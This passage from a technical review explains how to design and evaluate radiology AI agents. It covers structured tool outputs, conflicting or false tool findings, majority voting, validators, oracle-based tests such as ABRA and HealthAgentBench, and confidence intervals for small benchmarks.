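A quick way to get these figures is to multiply the odds before the test by the ratio of the true-positive rate to the false-positive rate, which here is 0.85/0.10 = 8.5. A 10% probability before the test means odds of 1 to 9. After a positive result the odds are 8.5 to 9, a probability of about 49%.

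An agent that reads "consolidation present" and knows that the patient has a cough will probably write that the patient has pneumonia. Its context doesn't include the fact that the consolidation finding is only about 50% likely to be correct. A fever or a raised white cell count could raise that probability well above 50%, but the agent needs the starting figure to weigh this evidence.

The sentence also merges strong and weak evidence. Suppose the tool has an internal score, and the 175 mentions divide like this:

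| Score | Patients with consolidation | Patients without | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 60 | 15 | 80% |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 25 | 75 | 25% |

The tool writes the same two words for both rows. In the terms of the inequality, the uncertainty about consolidation in these 1,000 patients is 0.47 bits per patient. The words "present" and "absent" remove 0.19 bits of it, and keeping the two score bands apart removes 0.23. The tool loses the 0.04-bit difference when it writes the sentence.

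### What a description should carry

A better description keeps what the reasoning model needs and cannot reconstruct. For the woman's radiograph, the tool could return a record like this one, with invented values:

```
finding:        pleural effusion, present
score:          0.72 (threshold 0.50)
track record:   40 of 55 such mentions correct on local test images,
                where 25% of patients had an effusion
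side:           patient's left ("L" marker visible)
place:          lower outer corner of the lung,
                box (1700, 2200) to (2250, 2700)
size:           reaches 24 mm up the chest wall
image quality:  slightly rotated, both lower corners visible
not assessed:   change over time (one image received), bones
image:          chest_today.png, 2500 × 3000 pixels, uncropped
```

When the agent received only the sentence "There is a small left pleural effusion", it told the woman that the fluid had not changed much. If it also receives the track record, it can tell her that there is probably still some fluid on the left, and that it cannot judge whether the amount has changed without the March X-ray. The track record comes from the hospital's own tests, so a developer has to measure it once and attach it. Code should do any arithmetic with it, such as adjusting for a clinic whose patients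 are healthier than the test group.

Fixed fields also let software check the answer. *The Diagnosis a Reporter Leaves Unspoken* (2026), on brain tumour MRI, criticises fluent report generators for lacking fields that a program could check and for defaulting to the most common diagnosis. It proposes a structured record with a short narrative instead. It also warns against filling the fields directly from a program's outline of the tumour, because the record can then contain only what the outline shows. If the outline missed a second tumour, the record would look complete but be wrong.

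The "not assessed" field keeps the agent from assuming that the bones are normal because they aren't mentioned, an assumption that would usually be correct for a radiologist's report. Like the "not on the page" option for photographed reports, it also makes invented entries less likely.

Image quality is the hardest field to trust. *Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) includes cases where models disagreed about the quality of the same image. Ordinary code can measure some aspects of quality, such as resolution and the share of pixels that are pure black or white. A model's statement that an image is "of good quality" should not increase confidence in its findings.

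When a case has several images, the text passed to the reasoning model should also state how they relate. In *Think Before You Locate* (2026), a medical VLM first describes each image in a series. Its descriptions are accurate but caption-like, and they rarely state how the images relate, for example that a shadow in one scan is absent from the earlier one. A second model therefore receives the original images along with the descriptions and makes the comparison itself. This fits the MedThinkVQA result that a summary across images helped more than captions. If the reasoning model cannot take images, one tool call should receive all the images to be compared and return the difference as a separate finding.

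The prompt affects what the vision model includes in its description. *Clarification as Supervision* (2025), which is about general images, tells its vision model to describe everything that could be relevant to the question, including positions and any visible text, but not to answer it. This keeps the vision model from writing a conclusion that the reasoner would then repeat as evidence. However, the question still determines what counts as relevant, so a radiology agent can make two calls, one for a general description without the question and one for the details the question needs.

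The record can't include every detail the agent might need, so the agent also needs access to the image. In *Clarification as Supervision*, the reasoning model can query a vision model for specific visual details, and the vision model answers from the picture. The woman's agent could query whether the shadow in the left corner has the curved upper edge typical of fluid, or send an enlarged crop of the box in the record. The same tool may repeat its first miss when queried again. If the reasoning model takes images, the software can give it the crop directly. The file name and coordinates also let a doctor open the same picture and look at the same spot.

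## Handling wrong and conflicting tool outputs

Even a detailed record, like the one for the woman's radiograph, can be wrong. The agent can recognise a crash or nonsense output from the text, but it can't recognise a plausible false statement that way, and *Not All Evidence Is Admissible* (2026) describes such statements as the typical failure of medical tools. Errors can also spread to later steps. In Ye and colleagues' examples, software that aligns two scans badly can change the judgment of whether a treatment is working, and a wrong outline changes the volume calculated from it.

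Models can do worse with a tool that returns false findings than with no tool. In *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), a small pilot study, this happened to all four models tested. The drop was 75.0 percentage points for the weakest model and 5.6 for the strongest, though it was statistically significant only for the two weakest. Some of the apparent resistance to false findings came from runs in which the model never called the tool. Claude Sonnet 5 made errors in 20% of 15 cases, but it called the tool in only eight of them, and its error rate in those was 37.5%. Such tests should count only the runs in which the model received the false output.

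In *MedToolFault and MedGuard*, Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) inserted six kinds of tool fault into tasks with patient records. Agents failed in 32.2% to 67.8% of the runs on tasks they could complete without the faults. A software layer that verified what the agent had read and clarified uncertain changes to records raised the success rate by 13.7 to 46.6 percentage points. Software can check a record against the database, but a new radiograph has no stored correct reading to check against, so imaging agents need other methods.

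### Failures recorded for Meissa

Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *MEISSA*, trained a 4-billion-parameter VLM to work as a medical agent. For chest X-rays, Meissa uses MedRAX's tools, including a grounding tool that draws a box around a finding the agent names. The paper includes several runs that went wrong.

One question was about an 18-year-old with bronchiolitis obliterans, a disease of the small airways, whose chest X-ray looked normal. Meissa made six calls to four tools, and none found anything abnormal. It then wrote that the side view showed a thickened, irregular bronchus, and chose the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the long log made it harder for the model to keep track of the evidence.

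Another question was why the same X-ray looked normal. Answering it requires medical knowledge rather than a finding from the image, but Meissa kept calling tools to search for abnormalities until the software stopped it after 25 steps without an answer.

A third run concerned a 70-year-old woman with a large mass in the left side of her chest. One VLM reported no tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the lung and heart). The report generator and the classifier both indicated fluid and partly collapsed lung. But when Meissa used the grounding tool to locate a tension pneumothorax, the tool drew a box, which Meissa treated as confirmation. The correct diagnosis was a teratoma, a type of tumour. None of the tools had mentioned a tumour, so choosing a different tool's output would not have given the right answer either.

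A box from a grounding tool is weak evidence that a finding exists. Chen and colleagues write that these tools return a box for any phrase, which is too strong, because the same tool twice returned nothing for the normal X-ray. Segmentation programs can also mark structures that aren't there. Asked to outline gastrointestinal tissue in a microscope image of a fungus, one program marked 121,312 pixels, and Meissa answered that the tissue was present. Meissa's training may have encouraged this mistake. The prompt used to generate its training examples told the model to overrule a negative report if the classifier's score was high and the grounding tool had located the finding.

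Meissa did better when tools failed obviously. On a question about a broken rib, one VLM returned "The patient, the patient, the patient..." and the grounding tool crashed. Meissa examined the X-ray directly, found the fracture and answered correctly. It recovered in 10 of 14 such cases. A text-only agent would have had only the two remaining outputs, a small effusion and some moderate disease scores, neither of which gave the fracture's position.

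On MedRAX's ChestAgentBench questions, always using tools was worse than never using them.

| Strategy | Accuracy | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| Never use tools | 54.2% | 1.2 seconds |
| Always use tools | 45.9% | 10.6 seconds |
| Let the trained model decide | 62.8% | 4.1 seconds |

When tool use was optional, Meissa answered 72% of the questions without it. Chen and colleagues attribute the poor results from constant tool use to long logs and misleading outputs on questions that didn't need a tool.

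### Error counts in MedVistaGym

*MEDVISTAGYM*, which describes a training environment with 15 tools, counts the tool-use errors in 100 wrong answers per benchmark from GPT-5 and from InternVL3-8B, a smaller open model. An answer could contain several errors.

| Error | GPT-5 | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed call | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Wrong parameter name | 0% | 16.1% |
| Value in an invalid format | 19.2% | 21.0% |
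| Valid value with the wrong content, such as the wrong region | 22.1% | 56.7% |
| Malformed or misread tool response | 31.9% | 15.5% |
| Wrong reasoning after a correct call | 11.6% | 73.8% |

InternVL3-8B's most common errors were wrong reasoning and wrong values. Neither triggers an error message, so a developer who monitors only failed calls would miss them. GPT-5's most common errors were malformed or misread responses, which better software around the model could partly fix.

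The models' accuracy without further training fits this difference. Direct access to tools lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 67.2% to 64.1%, but it reached 71.6% when it used tools through the MedVistaGym environment. InternVL3-8B fell from 54.7% to 38.9% in the same environment. Training it on examples of successful runs, and then with rewards for tool use given only when the final answer was right, raised its accuracy to 63.1%.

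Some errors remained after training. In one case, three tools correctly outlined, enlarged and located a fracture on a wrist X-ray, but the trained model called it a Jones fracture, which is a break in the foot. Ordinary code could catch this by comparing the body part in the diagnosis with the one in the image.

### Learning which tool to follow

Huai, Yang and Li (2026), in *Which Tool Response Should I Trust?*, trained an agent to choose between two VLMs, MedGemma 4B and Lingshu 7B, when they disagree about a chest X-ray. The agent's own model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also receives the image. They prompt it during training to pick an answer at random when the tools conflict. It earns 1 point for a correct final answer and 0.1 for each of two formatting rules it follows. Over many attempts, it learns which tool does better on which kind of question, so nobody has to write down the tools' strengths.

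On 618 multiple-choice questions, the agent answered 73.8% correctly, compared with 70.2% for Lingshu and 66.7% for MedGemma. When the tools disagreed and one of them was right, the agent chose the right one 63.8% of the time, compared with 46.6% to 57.5% for other ways of combining the answers. In one example, the trained agent followed MedGemma's short, correct answer, while an agent without this training followed Lingshu's wrong one, probably because it came with a more detailed analysis.

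Always following Lingshu would have come fairly close to the trained agent's accuracy without any training. The published percentages imply that there were 174 such disagreements, and that Lingshu was right in about 98 (56%) and MedGemma in about 76. The trained agent was right in 111, or 13 more than Lingshu. On the largest group of questions, where the two tools were about equally accurate, the agent chose correctly 56.3% of the time, not much better than chance.

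The agent was trained and tested on different questions from the same benchmark, so its preferences may not suit another hospital's images. These preferences may also become outdated when a developer replaces a tool, a limitation that the *RadAgent* paper acknowledges for its own trained agent.

A written ranking of tools is easier to update. The prompt used to create Meissa's training examples ranks the tools by type of question. For an acute finding such as a pneumothorax, it puts the report generator first, then the classifier if its score is above 0.6. For questions about left and right, it excludes LLaVA-Med. A developer could write a similar list from local test results, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how much the ranking helps.

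An agent doesn't always have to choose between conflicting tool outputs. In *Mind the Tool Failures* (2026), an agent consults several of six chest X-ray tools and gives its diagnosis as a probability. The agent is prompted to treat disagreement as a sign of uncertainty, so conflicting scores can lead to an answer such as 0.6 instead of a plain "yes".

### Checking each statement against the image

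*CXRAgent* has a validator that looks in the image for evidence for and against each statement from a tool. A blunted lower corner of the lung, for example, could support a finding of effusion. The validator rates its confidence as high, medium or low. If the rating is low, the agent calls a tool that does the same job with a different architecture. If doubt remains, the agent notes it in the final report.

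The VLM that runs the agent is also the validator, so it may give a low rating to a real finding that it can't detect itself. A tool's statement may also influence what it finds in the image. In the paper's failure case, a tool reported small effusions on both sides. The validator found slight blunting of the corners and judged the statement plausible, but the radiologist's report described a clouded area only at the base of the left lung.

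The validator improved accuracy on CheXbench, a set of chest X-ray questions. With Qwen-VL-Max running the agent, accuracy was 60.3% without tools, 63.0% with tools and 65.4% with tools and the validator. With GPT-4o, accuracy was 59.9%, 60.5% and 64.3%, so most of the gain came from the validator.

The researchers also tested the validator on conflicting outputs. They took four-option questions and presented each option as the output of a different tool, so one output was right and three were wrong. The table compares the results with the same models' accuracy on the same type of question without tools.

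| Image source and model | No tools | Four conflicting outputs | Four conflicting outputs, with validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR, GPT-4o | 29.7% | 25.6% | 27.7% |
| MIMIC-CXR, Qwen-VL-Max | 31.7% | 26.1% | 31.8% |
| CheXpert, GPT-4o | 49.7% | 42.0% | 46.2% |
| CheXpert, Qwen-VL-Max | 51.4% | 43.7% | 45.6% |

The four outputs only repeated the answer options, so an ideal agent would have ignored them and scored the same as without tools. The validator recovered all of the lost score in one case and part of it in the other three.

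This method requires a model that can read images, so CXReasonAgent's text-only model can't use it. Lee and colleagues have not shown that the agent detects wrong measurements in any other way.

### Checking a report against disease scores

A text-only agent can still compare the outputs of two tools. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (Cheng, Wen and Lu, 2026) describes RAD-LINTER, a checker built to do this. An image classifier scores an X-ray for nine findings, and a language model with 1.5 billion parameters compares the scores with a written report. The model flags a finding scored above 0.6 if the report omits it, denies it or describes it as uncertain, and a finding scored below 0.2 if the report describes it as present.

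Keyword rules can make the same comparison, but they often misread the report. For example, the "no" in "no evidence of consolidation, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion" applies to all three findings, but a rule that checks only nearby words may miss this.

Cheng and colleagues tested the checker, RAD-LINTER, by combining pairs of real reports with pairs of score lists from other patients. Each report and each list appeared once in a combination that agreed and once in one that conflicted, so a checker that used only one of the two would be right half the time. RAD-LINTER classified 98.5% of the 524 combinations correctly, compared with 80.5% for keyword rules. The rules did about as well as RAD-LINTER when the report omitted or denied a finding with a high score, but were right only 64.7% of the time when the wording was uncertain. On a second set that included reports with more ambiguous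 wording, RAD-LINTER scored 93.4% and the rules 75.3%.

The same language model scored 52.7% before training on this task and flagged 210 of the 262 combinations that agreed. A small model therefore needs training for it. Larger models might not, but the study didn't test any.

These figures measure agreement with the scores, not whether the report is right. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients have an effusion, the reports miss 10 of these, and no report mentions an effusion that isn't there. If the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, it gives a high score to 8 of the 10 missed effusions and to 90 of the 900 patients without one. A checker that finds every disagreement between report and score would flag all 98 reports, but only 8% of the flags would point to a real omission. That may be acceptable if a radiologist reviews the flags, but an agent should not rewrite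 a report because of a flag.

### When tools make the same mistake

RadAgent's rule of following the majority can fail when most of its tools are wrong, which the experiment with users' hints didn't test.

Voting works best when tools make different mistakes. Suppose three tools each answer a yes-or-no question about 100 radiographs, and each gets 20 wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong about the same radiograph is

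```
3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104
```

The vote would therefore be wrong about 10 times instead of 20. Now suppose all three tools were trained on the same public collection, in which many skin folds were wrongly labelled as pneumothoraxes. All three are wrong on the same 15 radiographs, and each tool's other five errors fall at random among the remaining 85. The table compares the two cases using invented numbers.

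| | Independent errors | 15 shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by each tool | 20 | 20 |
| Errors by majority vote | about 10 | about 16 |
| Radiographs on which all three agree | about 52 | about 86 |
| Share of these unanimous answers that are wrong | 1.5% | 17% |

When tools share errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is much less reliable. Related tools can also outvote a better one. If two versions of the same model misread the same 20 radiographs and a third tool misreads only 10, a majority vote always matches the pair and makes 20 errors.

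Real tools can get the same questions wrong. Figures from Huai and colleagues imply that Lingshu got about 184 of the 618 questions wrong, and that MedGemma also got about 108 of those wrong, or 59%. MedGemma's error rate across all the questions was 33%. The overlap could come from shared training data, difficult images or mistakes in the benchmark's answers.

Tools with different architectures, like those CXRAgent chooses, can still make the same errors because they can learn from the same images and labels. A developer can measure how often their errors overlap by running the tools on local images with reliable answers. If two tools are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on about 4 of 100 images. If both are wrong on 15, the agent should treat them as roughly one source.

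Ordinary code, rather than a language model, should count any votes. In one of Meissa's runs on a text question, three simulated specialists all gave the correct answer, "no". The model acting as moderator was supposed to follow the majority but answered "yes".

### Working rules

Four rules for building an agent follow from these failures:

- Record every output, including error messages, empty results and statements the agent rejected. If the log keeps only the accepted outputs, nobody can find out later that the tools disagreed.
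- Tell the reader about disagreement. If a report generator describes an effusion and a segmentation program finds no fluid, the woman's agent could write: "One program reported a small amount of fluid on the left, and another found none." It should not blend the two into "a trace of fluid", which neither tool reported.
- Limit the number of calls. Averaged across its benchmarks, Meissa's accuracy was 55.6% without tools, 60.4% with up to three calls and 61.3% without a limit. On easy questions, it fell slightly as the limit rose. The software should enforce the limit and block identical repeat calls unless the first one failed. A full CT report needs more calls than a single question, so the limit should apply to each question or each part of the checklist.
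- Allow "nothing found" as a result. An empty response can mean that a tool searched and found nothing, or that it never ran, so each tool should also return a status.

| Status | Example | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The tool drew a box around possible fluid | Check with a different kind of tool that the finding is present |
| Not found | The tool searched both lungs and outlined no fluid | Accept the result, taking into account how often the tool misses fluid |
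| Could not assess | The lower corner of the lung is outside the picture | Ask for another image, or state that the area was not assessed |
| Failed | The program crashed or returned repeated words | Try once more or use another tool, and never treat the failure as "not found" |

The agent also needs to be able to answer that an X-ray is normal or that the evidence is insufficient. If it can only name a disease, it may keep searching a normal X-ray, as Meissa did, or invent a finding. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Meissa has no way to decline to answer. Their training method also kept only runs that ended with a correct answer, so it gave the model no examples of stopping because the evidence was insufficient.

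## Measuring a whole pipeline

A pipeline can do badly even when each part does well in its own test. Suppose the woman's agent prepares 95% of images correctly, its vision tool describes 85% of those correctly, and the language model draws the right conclusion from 95% of the correct descriptions. Ignoring cases where a mistake still leads to the right conclusion, the system succeeds for 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 77% of patients. A developer who measures only this overall rate can't tell which part to improve.

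One way to measure how much a part's errors lower a pipeline's score is to replace that part's output with the correct output, run the same test again and see how much the score rises. In radiology, this usually means giving the agent correct findings, which is called an oracle condition.

### ABRA

Maksudov and colleagues used this method in ABRA, published in May 2026. The agent works in OHIF, an open-source scan viewer, through 21 tools. It can scroll through slices, change the window, switch series, fetch a slice as a picture, draw an outline and file a report. It starts with an instruction and the viewer's settings and has to request every picture.

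Ten models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, attempted each of the 655 tasks once. The last column gives the range of their average outcome scores.

| Task | Number | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Set a slice, window or series | 60 | 95–100% |
| Look up facts in the file headers | 90 | 56–100% |
| Name the type of scan or the window in a picture | 99 | 43–88% |
| Outline a lung nodule | 151 | 0–25% |
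| Outline a nodule that a simulated detector has found | 51 | 69–100% |
| Report on a breast MRI | 50 | 6–64% |
| Report on a breast MRI from a simulated detector's findings | 50 | 58–100% |
| Find new lesions on a follow-up chest CT | 104 | 0–2% |

#### The scoring formula

Each attempt gets three scores between 0 and 1, and ABRA combines them:

```
S = 0.20 × Planning + 0.30 × Execution + 0.50 × Outcome
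```

The planning score compares the agent's tool calls with a reference list, ignoring their order, and subtracts up to 0.30 for extra calls. The execution score combines the share of calls that ran without errors (weighted at 40%), the number of turns (25%), sensible settings (20%) and recovery from errors (15%). The outcome score measures whether the result is right.

For outlining nodules, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.73 on planning, 0.99 on execution and 0.02 on outcome. It almost never outlined the nodule, yet its combined score is 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.45. Across all tasks, the ten models' combined scores lie between 0.64 and 0.70. On their own, these scores could make the models look like moderately good radiology assistants, so the outcome score is better read separately.

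The outcome score for an outline is the area it shares with the radiologists' outline, divided by the area the two cover together. Maksudov and colleagues adjust it so that a well-placed circle doesn't lose points for its shape. The score is still strict because a typical nodule in the single-slice tasks is only about 12 pixels wide. A circle of exactly the right size that is 6 pixels off-centre scores about 0.24.

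However, in the 129 tasks that named the slice and the window, the models' outlines were typically 34 to 135 pixels from the nodule, too far to be near misses. Claude Sonnet 4.6 drew a circle with a 12-pixel radius 67% of the time, and GPT-5.4 nano chose an 18-pixel radius 69% of the time, which suggests that the circle's size depended little on the image.

#### The paired design

Two of the tasks come in two versions. In the real version, the agent can fetch pictures but has no detector. In the oracle version, it has no pictures but can call a simulated detector that returns the correct outline or the correct fields for the report. The table shows the outcome scores.

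| Model | Nodule, real | Nodule, oracle | Breast report, real | Breast report, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 100% | 64% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3% | 98% | 32% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0% | 96% | 12% | 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0% | 95% | 35% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0% | 91% | 47% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 25% | 90% | 18% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 14B | 0% | 90% | 35% | 100% |
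| Gemma 4 | 8% | 88% | 6% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 84% | 42% | 94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16% | 69% | 50% | 58% |

The models operated the viewer properly, scoring at least 89% on execution in the real nodule task. Most of the loss disappeared when the detector supplied the finding, and Maksudov and colleagues conclude that seeing the nodule is the bottleneck.

The oracle version also reveals errors unrelated to vision. Gemini 3 Pro called the detector every time but failed to submit a breast report in 42% of the tasks. Gemma 4 altered the detector's outline in 44% of the single-slice tasks, although it only had to copy it. Ordinary code can prevent both errors by passing the outline on unchanged and checking that the agent has submitted a report.

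#### Guessing a breast MRI report

An agent can score well on the breast reports without seeing any images, though these reports look like the models' best result on real images. The patients come from a breast cancer collection, so many of the five scored fields usually have the same value from patient to patient. An agent also gets half the points for a BI-RADS category or lesion count that is off by one. BI-RADS is a standard scale of how suspicious a breast finding is.

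The table works out the score of an agent that files the same report for every patient, with invented frequencies.

| Field | Weight | How often the fixed answer is right | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side | 0.25 | 50% | 0.125 |
| BI-RADS category | 0.30 | 60%, and one off in another 30% | 0.225 |
| Number of lesions | 0.20 | 70%, and one off in another 20% | 0.160 |
| Lesion takes up contrast dye | 0.15 | 100% | 0.150 |
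| Quarter of the breast | 0.10 | 25% | 0.025 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.685 |

With these frequencies, the fixed report would beat all ten models. The real frequencies may be less favourable, but a developer can calculate this baseline for any test, and a model's score means little without it. A fixed answer would not work for finding a new lesion on a follow-up CT. In the 90 tasks with one new lesion, the models' answers were typically 13 to 18 cm from the lesion.

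#### How far the ABRA result carries

*EarthVerse* (2026), a benchmark for Earth science agents, states that a clean oracle test should remove one obstacle and leave the model, its budget, the tools and the scoring unchanged. ABRA departs from this because its oracle version also removes the images and has 51 nodule tasks, compared with 151 in the real version. These differences are unlikely to explain the result, because the gaps are 53 to 98 points.

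A more serious limit is that the oracle task only requires copying. The detector is never wrong, so the test can't show how an agent would handle a real detector that misses some nodules and reports others that don't exist. The task also involves few steps. Zheng and colleagues gave models perfect simulated tools for longer jobs, such as diagnosing, measuring and then writing a treatment plan. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best of five recent models, completed 69% of the regular tasks but only 33% of the hardest. It often planned a sensible sequence and then passed the wrong output to the next tool. Vision is the main problem in short tasks, but developers of longer pipelines should also expect errors in passing results between tools.

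*DeepTumorVQA* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) deals with the perfect-detector problem by adding a third version. Its agents answer questions about tumours on abdominal CT using measurements from experts' outlines, measurements from an automatic segmentation program, or cropped pictures only. The difference in score between the first two versions shows how much the program's errors matter, and the gap between the first version and a perfect score shows how much the agent gets wrong by itself.

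They also split the questions into four stages: recognising a lesion, measuring it, combining observations and applying medical knowledge. Without tools or extra training, the general 2D models scored 50% to 58% on recognition, where many questions are yes-or-no, and 24% to 32% on measurement, where guessing among four options gives 25%. A senior radiologist scored 40% on the measurement questions, so part of the difficulty is that organ volumes are hard to estimate by eye.

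### HealthAgentBench

By late 2026 there were stronger models than those in ABRA. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; current version October) tested six agents, all newer than ABRA's. The agents work at a command line with image-processing software and no internet access, and write their own programs to open a scan. Of the 75 tasks, 30 are radiological. The table shows how many tasks each agent passed in a single attempt.

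| Agent | X-ray reports (of 10) | CT labels (of 10) | Knee MRI (of 10) | All 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6 | 3 | 2 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 38 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 4 | 3 | 1 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 1 | 0 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 24 |

In the X-ray tasks, the agent receives the radiographs, any earlier examinations and a draft report with planted errors, such as a swapped side or "worsening" in place of "stable". It has to correct the errors without adding findings. GPT-5.4 then compares the result with the original report five times, and the agent passes if at least three comparisons show no clinically significant error. In one passed case, Claude Sonnet 5.5 corrected how an enlarged heart had changed over time, the location of a calcification and a false statement about fluid in the lungs. In a failed case,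 it placed emphysema in the lower lungs instead of the upper.

This task is easier than writing a report, because the agent knows that the draft contains errors and never has to find something the draft left out. The earlier reports may also reveal some corrections, so a run without images would be useful. The judge is another weak point. *MARO* (2026), a study of question answering over policy reports, notes that language-model judges can favour output like their own and can give different verdicts on identical calls. Taking five votes reduces the inconsistency but not the bias, and the judge, GPT-5.4, comes from the same company as three of the agents.

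In the CT tasks, the agent gets one chest CT and a list of findings, and must label each finding as present or absent. Claude Opus 5.5 got five of six labels right on one scan but missed a hiatal hernia (part of the stomach pushed up into the chest), so it failed the task. In the MRI tasks, the agent examines the knees of three patients for two kinds of tear, and all six yes-or-no answers must be right.

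Several agents failed after careful work. On one set of knees, Opus 5.5 looked at all three planes, got second readings from additional copies of itself, and still got one of the six answers wrong. On another, the software had removed earlier pictures from Claude Sonnet 5.5's context. The agent wrote that some of its descriptions were not based on a picture, then reopened the images. Liu and colleagues can't tell how much the removal contributed to its errors. A test of the vision model alone would not have revealed this problem.

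Longer, more expensive runs didn't guarantee more passes. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each passed two MRI tasks, but Opus 5.5 took 34 minutes and cost $14.57 per task, compared with 7.5 minutes and $2.43 for Astra.

### What ten tasks can support

Three passes out of ten is an observed rate of 30%. The agent's true rate on many similar tasks could be quite different, and a 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well. Liu and colleagues use Wilson intervals for their overall results, which work for small samples. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of tasks and z = 1.96, the limits are

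```
(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)
```

For p = 0.3 and n = 10 this gives 11% to 60%.

| Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–28% |
| 1 of 10 | 2–40% |
| 3 of 10 | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 31–83% |
| 30 of 100 | 22–40% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27–33% |

The CT results therefore show that none of the agents reliably passes such tasks, but they can't be used to rank the agents. Only tasks that one agent passes and the other fails help to compare the two. GPT-6 Astra passed three tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol passed one, so if Astra passed everything that Sol passed, they differ on two. If the agents were equally good, both of those tasks would favour the same agent half the time. Chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level only when there are at least six such tasks, all favouring the same agent (2 × 0.5⁶ = 3%).

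A large number of tasks can also mislead if they come from few patients. ABRA's 151 nodule tasks use 22 nodules in nine patients. If results from the same patient have a correlation of 0.3, an invented but plausible figure, those tasks give about as much information as 26 independent ones. Chen and colleagues report an interval of ±1 percentage point for their 10,000 questions, but the questions come from 991 scans. If results from the same scan had a correlation of only 0.1, the interval would be about ±1.4 points.

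### All-or-nothing scoring and labels from reports

Liu and colleagues require every label to be right, to keep agents from passing by luck. An agent that guesses six yes-or-no labels gets all six right once in 64 attempts on average. But small error rates also add up under this rule, as they did for the fields of a results sheet. If errors are independent, the pass rate is the accuracy per label raised to the sixth power.

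| Accuracy per label | Pass rate with six labels |
|---|---|
| 70% | 12% |
| 82% | 30% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 95% | 74% |
| 99% | 94% |

A pass rate of 30% can thus occur when 82% of the labels are right. Real errors cluster on difficult scans, so label accuracy at that pass rate could also be lower. An accuracy of 82% isn't necessarily impressive either if most findings on the list are absent from the scans.

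All-or-nothing scoring works for checking whether a label list could go out without corrections. But it gives the same zero to an agent that misses one hiatal hernia and one that misreads everything, and it counts a missed hernia the same as a missed tumour. A local test should report the pass rate alongside sensitivity and specificity for each finding.

Errors in the reference labels also lower the pass rate. The CT labels come from radiologists' reports, so an error can enter when the radiologist reads the scan or when software extracts the label from the text. Liu and colleagues reduced extraction errors by keeping only findings that the report explicitly describes as present or absent. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (2026) describes how a radiology fellow and a senior radiologist checked labels in CT-RATE, the collection these scans come from, including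 1,800 labels from 100 random reports. They compared the labels with the report text, so this check also can't find a hernia that the original radiologist overlooked.

If 5% of the labels are wrong, a perfect reader would match all six only 74% of the time, and the pass rate of an agent with 90% accuracy would drop from 53% to 40%. The loss varies by finding. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two radiologists reread 120 public chest X-rays and disagreed with the labels most often on pneumonia, pneumothorax and pleural effusion. Much of this disagreement was real variation between readers, since these findings can be subtle on a single frontal view.

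If a radiologist reviewed only the cases where the agent and the label disagree, the results would favour the agent. The review would correct wrong labels that had counted against the agent, but miss cases where both were wrong in the same way. The radiologist should also review a random sample of the cases where the agent and the label agree.

### Repeating the same run

Answers can vary between identical runs even at settings meant to prevent this, according to *MARO*. ABRA and HealthAgentBench both ran each task once. The best measurements of this variation come from coding agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 60,000 runs in which the score from a single run over 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), detecting a 2-point improvement took about nine runs, and a 1-point improvement about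 36.

An average score can stay steady across repeated runs while results on individual cases vary. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test scenarios. The overall score had a mean of 67.3 out of 100 and a standard deviation of only 0.9, but the agent passed 15 scenarios every time, failed one every time and gave mixed results on the other 16.

Bluethgen and colleagues recommend reporting the chance that several attempts all succeed. Suppose two agents are each right 80% of the time. The first has an 80% chance of being right on every patient, so it is right in all three of three runs for 51% of them. The second is always right for 80% of patients and always wrong for the rest. Repeated runs reveal which of the first agent's answers are shaky, but not the second agent's errors.

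Repeated runs cannot replace additional cases. Zhou (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times on 99 programming problems and found that repetition could narrow the confidence intervals for new problems by at most 23%, and by 14% for the median model. Two or three runs were enough to separate the random variation between runs from the differences between problems. Two or three runs are also a sensible start in radiology, where labelling another case takes a radiologist's time and another run costs a few cents or dollars.

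### A test on local cases

The developer should write down the question and the pass rule before running anything. For the woman's agent, the question is whether there is fluid, on which side, and whether it has changed. The rule should also state which errors count as serious, such as naming the wrong side.

The cases should be consecutive examinations from the hospital's own recent archive, including normal ones, because a hand-picked set of interesting cases gives a different error rate. The number of cases needed depends on the rarest finding that matters. If an agent finds 45 of 50 effusions, its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 96%. If it finds 180 of 200, the interval narrows to 85% to 93%. If 5% of examinations show an effusion, collecting 50 effusions takes about 1,000 examinations. The developer can add known cases of a rare finding to measure sensitivity,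 but should leave them out when calculating what share of alerts is correct.

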